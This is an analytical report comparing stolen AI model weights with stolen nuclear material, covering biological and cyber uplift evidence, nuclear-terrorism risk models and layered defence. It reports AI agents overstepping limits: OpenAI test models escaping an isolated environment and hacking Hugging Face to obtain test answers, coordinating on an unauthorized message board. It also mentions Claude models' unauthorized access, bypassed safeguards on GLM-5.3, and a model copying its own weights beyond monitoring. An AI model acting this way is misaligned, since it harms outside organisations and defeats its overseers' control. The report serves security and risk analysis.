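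In July, after the intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company says it would usually take, and no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

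Hugging Face did not mention having to retrain GLM-5.2 for this. The safeguards that had stopped the work were in the hosted services, and running its own model was enough to avoid them. A thief who runs stolen weights can avoid them the same way. Unless the weights are hardware-bound, the developer cannot refuse a request or cut anyone off. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) places hardware-binding among the ten most important priorities in the field.

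Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one.

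## Is a running model comparable to a finished weapon?

A running model is close to a finished weapon for hacking, but much further from one for biology, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. A state that wants AI workers can use a stolen model immediately, but its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. How well the contrast with fissile material holds therefore depends on what the thief wants to do.

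### The objection about endpoints

The comparison between stolen weights and stolen nuclear material uses different endpoints. It includes all the work needed to produce a functioning bomb, but only the work needed to get the model running, at which point the model has harmed nobody. A sceptic could say that a thief with a running model has something like a team of knowledgeable assistants, and so is in the position of a bomb project that has just hired its physicists, not one that has finished a bomb.

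The objection is fair, so both counts should continue until harm occurs. This adds little for a crude bomb, perhaps a journey by truck. For a model it may add minutes or years, depending on what has to happen to the model's output. A model outputs text, which can include commands and program code that software passes straight to a computer to run. An AI agent is a model connected to tools in this way. When an agent hacks, the commands it outputs carry out the attack, whereas in biology the output is advice that somebody has to act on with real materials.

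### Biology

A group that wanted a biological weapon would still need materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to use the weapon. Some of these are subject to checks. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen customers to block harmful pathogens, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI.

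The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, as they would for a thief.

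Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit at all, but it makes a fivefold benefit very unlikely.

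AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hands-on trials of this kind are rare, and Hong and colleagues note that earlier ones were short or had at most ten participants.

The trial probably made the job easier than it would be for a real group by supplying a fully equipped laboratory. But participants worked alone and without a teacher, which made it harder, since a real group could recruit someone with training. Nine novices did finish, five of them without any AI.

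Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, have since argued in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the weak result was due in large part to the models of the time. They reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on one planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting this step right. Only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench, which suggested that the problem was a lack of laboratory skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 who had taken a workable plan to the bench, so the success rate there could have been about two in five instead of one in five. The models had often given wrong advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a stolen current model might help a novice more than the trial suggests.

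AI already makes a large difference to the parts of the work that need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people, on computer-based tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had people without expertise write plans for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible plan than those with only the internet, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Odds are not the same as likelihood, so if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54 percent of the AI group did.

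AISI may also have seen larger effects in the lab than Active Site did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that internal studies showed novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. A success in an internal study is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but AISI has tested more models than almost anyone else.

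Scientists also disagree about how far inexperience prevents misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. But skill is only one obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. Presumably they expected the other obstacles, and the scarcity of people who want to start an outbreak, to limit the increase.

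Developers' assessments of stronger models are less reassuring than the 2025 trial. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model underlying both could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Because they are the same model, a thief who copied Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos.

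SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls OpenAI's model highly capable but finds no distinct step up in biology from earlier models. SecureBio tested several versions before the model's release in November 2026, including one with no biological safeguards, which is roughly the version a thief would create.

Scientists, as well as novices, might use a stolen model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report*. Some of the users were state-backed research groups, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. That headline overstates the facts, since potentially dangerous research is not the same as an attempt to build a weapon. But such users already have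 laboratories and training, so most of the obstacles a novice faces do not apply to them. Anthropic would not have known about their research if they had been running a stolen copy.

For a novice, then, the biological route still includes something like weaponization, because difficult physical work remains between stealing the model and causing harm. That work is much shorter for a trained team with a laboratory, as it was for a prepared state with stolen uranium. Unlike the theft of uranium, though, the theft of a model doesn't bring the team any closer to having the materials. The model helps with a project the team could have attempted without it.

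### Cyber attack

A hacker with a capable model needs targets, computers to attack from, and a way to turn access into money or damage, but none of these requires a rare material or a workshop. Events in July 2026 also showed that a model can do much of the work between choosing a target and breaking into it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public service (OpenAI, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. These models were the autonomous intruder that Hugging Face had reported that month.

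The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from another research group to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a shared message board, which nobody had authorized, to coordinate the attack. There were roughly 700 agents, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Some news reports refer to two agents, apparently because two models were involved, but a single model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

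The set-up resembled what a thief would have, a leading model with weakened refusals and no filters around it, though no weights were stolen. Nobody had to give the model a plan of attack or even name the victim. A thief with hostile aims would presumably do both, which should make the attack easier for the model.

OpenAI did have more computing power than most thieves. It says the models spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" just on reaching the internet. At the rates measured for Kimi K3, running 700 agents at once would take a few hundred accelerators. A gang with one server could try something similar, but it would have to use far fewer agents and would progress more slowly.

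Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side. But when Hugging Face went public on July 16, it did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, which a criminal would not have done.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations and found similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Models had been getting better at hacking for some time. In early 2024, leading models completed just over 10 percent of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025 they completed about half, and one had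 completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

A break-in alone does not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke in to get test answers and did far less damage than any nuclear explosion would. To black out a city, an attacker also has to reach the equipment that runs the grid and know how to make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only highly skilled operatives or states could carry out such operations, but they expected AI to change that. They noted that the software in power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, whereas web browsers get frequent updates. If they are right, the most serious targets are also among the least able to fix flaws as fast as a model finds them.

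The objection about endpoints is therefore weakest here. Stealing data or money with a running model takes few further steps, and models have taken some of those steps without anyone asking them to. Physical destruction takes more steps, though most of them are work at a computer.

### AI research and economic work

A state may steal a model to do the work of software engineers, analysts and AI researchers, rather than to attack anyone. For that purpose, the model's ordinary output is already the product, so the state could give the model useful work on the first day it ran.

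A much-discussed possibility is that AI could take over AI research. To illustrate it, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the whole effort only made progress ten times as fast, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This thought experiment assumes fully autonomous research, and evaluations in mid-2026 found that models fell short of that. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, although METR's tests were too easy to find the model's upper limit. In September, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 well below its own researchers and engineers.

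A state could benefit without full automation by using the model as companies do, to speed up the work of people it already employs. Either use would require chips, and AI research needs them both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they propose. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips "the currency of economic power" for this reason, and argue that a nation's strength will depend on how many chips it has as well as how capable its AI systems are. Stealing weights would give a state a more capable system without adding to its supply of chips.

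Economic use of a stolen model also has no moment comparable to a detonation. The thief's gain and the victim's loss would build up for as long as the model stayed useful.

### Material, design or weapon?

If the remaining work varies so much, the right nuclear comparison for the weights is not obvious. It might be fissile material, a bomb design or the bomb itself.

The best-known answer, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compares uranium to AI chips rather than to model weights. The paper's stated goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. It compares making chips to enriching uranium, since both are intricate and expensive. It also compares the amount of computing behind a model to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, because computing strongly affects the model's ability and fissile material affects the bomb's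 yield.

They treat weights and research ideas as sensitive information, comparable to the design details of nuclear weapons and the laboratory protocols for biological ones. The worry in each case is that nobody can take the information back once it is public. Elsewhere, however, they class chips and research ideas as inputs, and weights and finished AI systems as outputs.

These two schemes do not correspond neatly. A bomb design is an input to making a bomb, not the output of an enrichment plant. Weights are information too, but producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, so stealing them is far more rewarding than stealing a design. The Livermore physicists needed only about three person-years for their bomb design, but nobody could recreate a leading model's weights with that much labour and no data centre.

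| | Fissile material | Bomb design | Finished bomb | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very costly to produce | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Used up in use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What the holder still needs | A design, other parts, skill | Material, other parts, skill | Delivery, perhaps a code | Accelerators, then whatever the task requires |

Model weights, in the last column, don't match any of the nuclear columns. They are as expensive to make as nuclear material and as easy to copy as a weapon design. They are closest to a finished bomb in how little a hacker has to add to use them. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a design that any well-equipped factory could turn into a working device within an hour, but no such design exists.

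### Has the physical barrier moved?

If chips are the counterpart of fissile material, a thief who has stolen model weights still faces a physical barrier, but it lies in obtaining the machines needed to run the model rather than in obtaining the weights. A thief with a stolen model and no chips to run it would be in the same position as someone with a bomb design and no plutonium.

This account describes a state's situation well but a small group's less well, partly because of the evidence behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on the computing used to make a model, and they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between that amount and scores on standard tests. A thief skips that stage and takes a model whose abilities were mostly determined by the developer's computing, so the thief's own chips mainly affect how many copies run and how fast.

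Chips also lack the sharp threshold that makes fissile material so easy to control. A tenth of the plutonium needed for a bomb can't make a smaller bomb, but a tenth of a data centre's accelerators can run about a tenth as many agents. One server is enough to run the model, and servers, unlike weapons-grade uranium, can be legally rented by the hour. Export controls on chips therefore hinder someone who needs 100,000 chips more than someone who needs eight.

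In biology, the main barrier is the need for a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and extra accelerators do little to replace them. A thief of model weights therefore still faces physical obstacles, but these depend on the thief's purpose and grow with the thief's ambitions. A thief of uranium has to overcome most of the physical obstacles before causing any explosion.

### Where the comparison understates weights

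Any comparison with nuclear objects misses some of what makes stolen weights useful. Weights are not used up, so a group that fails against one target can use the same model against another that day.

Weights also have many uses, so more people have a reason to want them. A gang of fraudsters could only sell uranium, but it could use a capable model to commit fraud. A thief could even steal weights before deciding what to use them for. Most of these uses would be far less harmful than a nuclear explosion, though they could also be far more frequent.

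The comparison's largest omission may be that a running model, unlike uranium, can help with the steps that remain. It can write attack software, suggest what to try next and explain why an experiment failed. UK AISI found that the best models of 2025 were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. In principle, a stolen model that no longer refused harmful requests could also advise someone who had stolen uranium, making it easier for them to build a bomb.

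AI agents are also beginning to do some of the laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked the supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. OpenAI tested how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, but only in simulation (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A thief without access to an automated laboratory gains little from this so far. If such laboratories become common and easy to hire, as accelerators already are, much of the physical work that now separates a running model from a biological weapon could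 become a service people can buy.

Comparing a running model to a finished weapon overstates the model's value in one respect, because the model becomes outdated much sooner. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a bomb design from the 1940s would still work. A stolen model is most valuable on the day of the theft. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that freely available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so within a year a thief might be able to download an equally good model.

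## How much does the missing barrier raise the stakes of a theft?

The lack of a barrier after theft raises the expected harm by the same factor that a barrier would reduce it. For fissile material, published estimates imply that this factor is anywhere from less than four to many thousands. The stakes of stealing weights also depend on how much better the stolen model is than the open-weight models anyone can download. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models overall, and six or seven months behind in hacking.

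### A simple model

The expected harm from theft is an average over many imagined years, most of which would pass without any theft. For each year, it is the product of three factors:

expected harm = chance of theft × chance of harmful use after a theft × size of the harm

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone steals a dangerous object, and a 10 percent chance that the thief then does harm with it. The yearly chance of harm is 0.1 percent. If the object is easy to use and the thief's chance of doing harm is 90 percent, the yearly chance of harm rises to 0.9 percent. To bring it back to 0.1 percent, the owner would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by a factor of nine, to about 0.11 percent.

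The factor of nine is 90 percent divided by 10 percent, so it doesn't depend on the chance of theft. A thief's chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so if half of all thieves already got past the barrier, removing it could at most double the harm. The effect of the missing barrier therefore depends on what share of thieves the nuclear barrier would stop, and two well-known calculations give very different estimates.

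### Mueller's twenty hurdles

In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist Mueller (2010) lists 20 hurdles that a terrorist group would have to clear to obtain HEU illicitly and build a crude device, the route most experts consider most likely. Five concern the theft, such as finding poorly guarded HEU and bribing insiders who stay loyal to the plot. The other 15 come afterwards and include escaping pursuit, smuggling the uranium across borders, setting up a workshop, keeping a skilled team together without leaks, moving a device that may weigh more than a ton, and setting it off. Mueller counts only one or two of the 20 as the technical work of making the device.

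Mueller then supposes that the group has an even chance of clearing each hurdle, which he considers far too high. Multiplying those chances gives the group a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of clearing all 20. With a one-in-three chance at each, it is 1 in 3,486,784,401. He calls such estimates "tentative and exploratory" but thinks the conclusion would hold under almost any adjustment.

### Bunn's model

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) reaches a much higher figure. He assumes that two groups in the world are capable of trying, each with a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. A group can try to get the material in four ways.

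| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 percent chance of getting the material. Bunn gives a group that has the material a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering it and setting it off. That group therefore has a 28 percent chance of causing an explosion, which makes the chance 5.6 percent for each attempt. (One equation in the article gives the chance of supply by a state as 0.5 instead of 0.05, but the result is based on the correct figure.) With an average of 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

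Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making a bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8 percent. A specialist writing on Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation plausible but said a rival estimate of 20 percent a year was about ten times too high.

### Why the results differ

Per attempt, Bunn's figure is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's. Splitting both calculations at the moment of theft shows where the gap comes from.

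| Stage | Mueller, at even odds | Bunn | Bunn's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 1 in 32 | 20% | 6 times |
| From material to explosion | 1 in 32,768 | 28% | 9,000 times |

They are fairly close on theft, so nearly all of their disagreement is about the barrier after it. Neither has data on that barrier, because no group is known to have reached it.

One reason for the gap is the number of steps. Bunn makes two guesses about what follows the theft, and Mueller makes 15. To reach Bunn's 28 percent, a group would need about a 92 percent chance at each of Mueller's 15 hurdles. Mueller says he could have divided some hurdles further, including one into three. If each of those three had even odds, as the original hurdle did, that change alone would lower the estimate from one in a million to one in four million, although the terrorists' task would be the same.

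A more serious problem is that the hurdles are not independent. Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is the chance that a group clears a hurdle after clearing all the earlier ones. Such a group is probably richer, more careful and better organised than most, so it also has a better chance at the next hurdle. Mueller tried to choose independent hurdles, but he concedes that they may not be statistically independent.

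Suppose one group in a hundred has a 95 percent chance at every hurdle, and the rest have slightly under 50 percent, so that the average is still 50 percent. A group picked at random then has about a 1 in 280 chance of clearing all 20 hurdles, and almost all of that chance comes from the one capable group. Mueller's estimate using a one-in-three chance at each hurdle gives overall odds of about 1 in 3.5 billion. He argues that even if this were a thousand times too low, the odds would still be only 1 in 3.5 million. But including the same capable group would raise the original estimate more than ten-million-fold.

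Attackers can also choose their timing and route. Bunn notes that many groups would probably wait for a good opportunity, so the attempts that happen should have better odds than a random one. Mueller himself points out that setting off the device on a ship in port would partly remove the last four hurdles.

Repeated attempts matter less to the dispute, because they would not help much if Mueller's figure for a single attempt were right. He calculates that even 100 attempts, with even odds at each barrier, would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single success, and he adds that defenders would learn from each failure what to fix.

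Mueller's list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but his multiplication does not justify odds of one in a million. Bunn avoids that error, but his 28 percent still depends on two guesses. It seems high for a typical group, because few groups have recruited competent people. The figure is more believable for a group that has prepared well before the theft.

People who think nuclear terrorism is nearly impossible have the most reason to worry about the missing barrier in AI theft. For the same size of harm, losing an object with no barrier after theft would be at most 3.6 times as dangerous as losing a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium if Bunn is right, but could be more than 30,000 times as dangerous if Mueller is right.

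It would also be hard to make up for a missing barrier with better security. Bunn calculates the effect of a programme that halves the success rate of both kinds of theft, cuts black-market success by 40 percent and discourages a fifth of attempts. The programme lowers the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent, a reduction of about half, but the invented example above required a ninefold reduction.

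### Applying the model to weights

Using stolen weights takes only a few steps, so wrongly assuming that the steps are independent causes little error. If the mixture of groups in the earlier example faced only three hurdles, 12.9 percent would clear them all, compared with 12.5 percent if every group had even odds at each one. A defender who assumed independence would be nearly right, but the estimate would be much less reassuring than one in a million.

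The thief can also try again with the same files. If a step works half the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts may not be independent, because a team that cannot reconstruct an unpublished architecture could fail the fifth time for the same reason as the first.

The chance of harmful use may be close to 90 percent for some kinds of harm. But a stolen model has many uses, so estimating the expected harm means multiplying the chance of each use by the size of its harm and adding up the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief has a 90 percent chance of committing fraud that costs $100 million and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The fraud adds $90 million to the expected harm and the disaster adds $1 billion. Most of the expected harm comes from the disaster, which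 is the use where a thief is most likely to face further barriers, such as the need for a laboratory.

Bunn puts the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion, including some of the wider economic and political effects, so the expected loss from each theft of enough material for a bomb is $1.12 trillion. With a 90 percent chance of use, stolen weights would have to cause about $1.24 trillion of harm on average to match that. The public evidence on current models does not support so high an average. The missing barrier makes a theft of weights more likely to lead to some harm, but it does not make that harm as large as the harm from a nuclear explosion.

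### What the simple model leaves out

The three factors are also linked. A barrier after theft discourages people from stealing, because they can see they would probably fail later. Bunn expects that a group's willingness to try depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. In the first example, if making the object easier to use also doubled the chance of theft, the yearly chance of harm would rise 18-fold instead of ninefold, from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

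The model also assumes one thief with one object, whereas a thief can sell or publish copies of weights. If ten holders each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 percent. A barrier that stops most holders therefore gives much less protection once copies have spread. A uranium smuggler cannot make copies to sell. According to a later version of Mueller's argument, published by the Cato Institute, there seems to be no commercial market for fissile material, and each sale would be a one-time affair.

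The loss of weights is also permanent. Stolen uranium is hard to recover, and Bunn writes that the problems of finding it "multiply a thousandfold" once it has left the building. But the danger ends if the police find all of it. Police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot tell whether the thief made another copy, so the cumulative chance of harmful use keeps rising until the model is too old to matter.

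Finally, the owner of stolen weights may not know about the theft. The Cato Institute chapter argues that better accounting makes it increasingly likely that someone will notice missing uranium, and that investigators would then question the few insiders who could have helped. Several of Mueller's hurdles involve pursuit, police alerts or reward money, which require someone to know that the uranium is gone. Copying weights leaves nothing missing, so their owner may have no reason to warn anyone or prepare for misuse. The owner may also underestimate the chance of another theft because it has counted only the thefts it noticed.

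An owner has ways to recognise a stolen model later. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the owner could then try on any suspicious model that appeared online. This would help against a thief who published the weights or sold access to them, but not against one who used them privately, because the owner would have no chance to enter the phrase.

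### What a theft adds to open-weight models

The stakes of a theft depend on how much harm it adds. If criminals could do the same damage with a model they had downloaded legally, stealing a better one would add little.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap changes constantly. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time between then and December 3.

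The gap is wider for hacking. In October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to an index by the research organisation Epoch AI (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, gives a similar gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

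These models are already good enough to be dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but a test reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the claim about ability. In that test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

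Stealing a leading public model gives the thief a lead of some months. Open-weight models reduce the danger the theft adds by giving everyone similar abilities, so they are no reason to think the total danger is small.

A few months can still matter a lot when a model can do something new. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have started attacking before the people who had to fix those flaws knew about most of them.

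The published gaps may also understate a thief's lead. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An intruder deep inside a developer's systems could steal one of those private models.

### Why steal weights at all?

A thief has less to gain commercially than the cost of training suggests. Banerjee argues that selling public access to a stolen model would be unprofitable, because even a state such as Russia lacks the accelerators and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, its owner could release it too and undercut the thief.

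The weights would also be of little help to a rival developer in training the next model, because they reveal much of the architecture but few of the training methods. But Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those methods too. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts that the resale value is high when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

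The remaining motives are more worrying. A thief might want a model without refusals for surveillance or weapons development, or might publish it because they believe AI should be open to all. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish, since that would reveal the theft and damage its relations with the victim's government. Banerjee also includes the possibility of a model copying its own weights to machines where nobody monitors it. A state's strongest motive may be to get an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

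Given this list, many ordinary criminals have little reason to steal weights, so theft is less likely. This is much less reassuring for a developer whose likely thief is an intelligence service, because such a service does not need to make a profit.

### Three kinds of thief

The missing barrier makes a different difference to each kind of thief.

| Thief | With stolen HEU | With stolen weights | Main gain over open-weight models |
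|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Can do little except sell it | Can run a few copies | Some months' lead in hacking and fraud |
| State with few chips | Might build a bomb, given time | Can run enough copies for selected tasks | Better tools for spying and cyber attack |
| Rival nuclear power | Gains almost nothing | Can run many copies | An unreleased model for research |

Without the barrier, a criminal group's chance of using what it steals rises from almost nothing to quite high, a larger proportional increase than for other thieves. The expected harm could still be modest, because a criminal group is less likely than a state to get into a leading developer's systems, and an open-weight model would probably work nearly as well for most frauds. The greatest danger is that the group sells or publishes the weights, because the harm then depends on what everyone who gets a copy does with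 it.

A state with few chips still faces a partial barrier to using a stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. A state with few chips could not run enough copies of a stolen model to replace a large workforce. But it may need only a few dozen copies to spy on a government or attack a power company, so a shortage of chips would hardly reduce the harm from those uses.

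Weaponization is not much of a barrier for a rival that already has nuclear weapons, so comparing model weights with fissile material is little help in judging its chance of using what it steals. The thefts differ in value, because more plutonium would barely change the rival's position, while a better AI model could improve its economy, intelligence services and research.

How much a thief gains depends on which model it steals. China's own companies make the best open-weight models, so stealing a released American model would save China a few months at most. An unreleased model could be worth far more. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes AI research five times as fast. A rival that had it for six months, with enough chips to test its ideas, would do two and a half years of research, a gain of two years. But the experiments and the model would compete for the same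 chips, which could reduce the gain.

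## How does defence in depth change?

Police, border guards and intelligence services still have a chance to stop a uranium thief from building a bomb. These later layers do little against stolen model weights, because nobody can take a copy back. Protection for weights therefore has to work before or during the copying. In late 2026, the leading American developers could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

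### The layers around nuclear material

At a nuclear site, the first layer uses sensors and patrols to detect intruders, walls and vaults to delay them, and armed guards to stop the theft. It works only if detection comes early enough for the guards to arrive in time. Suppose breaking into a vault takes ten minutes and the guards need eight to get there. They will arrive in time if the alarm sounds at the start of the break-in, but too late if it sounds halfway through.

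Accounting is meant to detect thefts that set off no alarm, especially thefts by insiders. Staff measure the material regularly and compare the results with their records, but the records can be poor. Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), notes that some countries had never taken a physical inventory and that nobody had a reliable figure for the world's stocks. Fissile material also moves between sites far more often than gold leaves Fort Knox, and each journey gives thieves another opportunity.

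If the thieves get away and somebody notices the theft, the police can pursue them, and the thieves lose any material the police recover. Radiation detectors at borders and ports offer another chance to find the material, but HEU is hard to detect because it gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it with lead.

Police and intelligence services can also pursue the people who would build the bomb. They can recruit informants, pose as buyers or sellers, and watch for purchases of unusual equipment. The last layer is forensics, in which laboratories measure the isotopes and impurities in seized material and compare them with known samples to find out where it came from. This can expose a site that is losing material, and it gives states that expect to be identified a reason not to supply terrorists with material.

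### Levi's case for imperfect layers

In a talk that the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* summarises, Levi argued that defenders need to succeed only once against a nuclear plot, because the plot has to succeed at every stage, from getting the material to setting off the device. Levi was reversing a warning that the Irish Republican Army gave the British government after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984: "we only have to be lucky once", while the government would have to be lucky always.

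So a layer can be worth having even if it fails most of the time. A plot with five stages and an 80 percent chance of passing each has a 33 percent chance of passing all five. If the defenders lower the chance at each stage to 70 percent, which might take only modest improvements, the chance of passing all five falls to 17 percent, even though each layer still fails to stop 70 percent of the plots that reach it.

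Levi compares smuggling nuclear material across borders with smuggling drugs. According to American estimates that Potter quotes, cocaine that left South America for the United States had only a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. Drug traffickers can accept these losses because they send many shipments and make large profits on those that arrive. A terrorist group with one batch of uranium might not accept the same odds. Levi also argues that many terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, avoid operations that are likely to fail, even if their members are willing to die. A mediocre layer of defence could therefore prevent an attack by deterring the group.

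The layers can also strengthen each other. Strong security at a site makes it more likely that someone will notice a theft, and an early warning makes border checks and police searches more effective. If a site is hard to rob, a group may turn to the black market, where the seller could be an undercover agent. Potter explains that Levi prefers stings that target buyers because governments that pose as buyers might tempt more people to steal.

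Other specialists put more weight on the first layer. The Tobin Project's *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* also calls for many layers, but it ranks stopping the theft as the most crucial because finding stolen material is much harder. Levi largely agrees, since his first recommendation is better security for weapons and materials. Potter mainly complains that Levi's book never defines the "less-than-worst-case" threats that defenders should plan for, which makes it hard to choose between layers.

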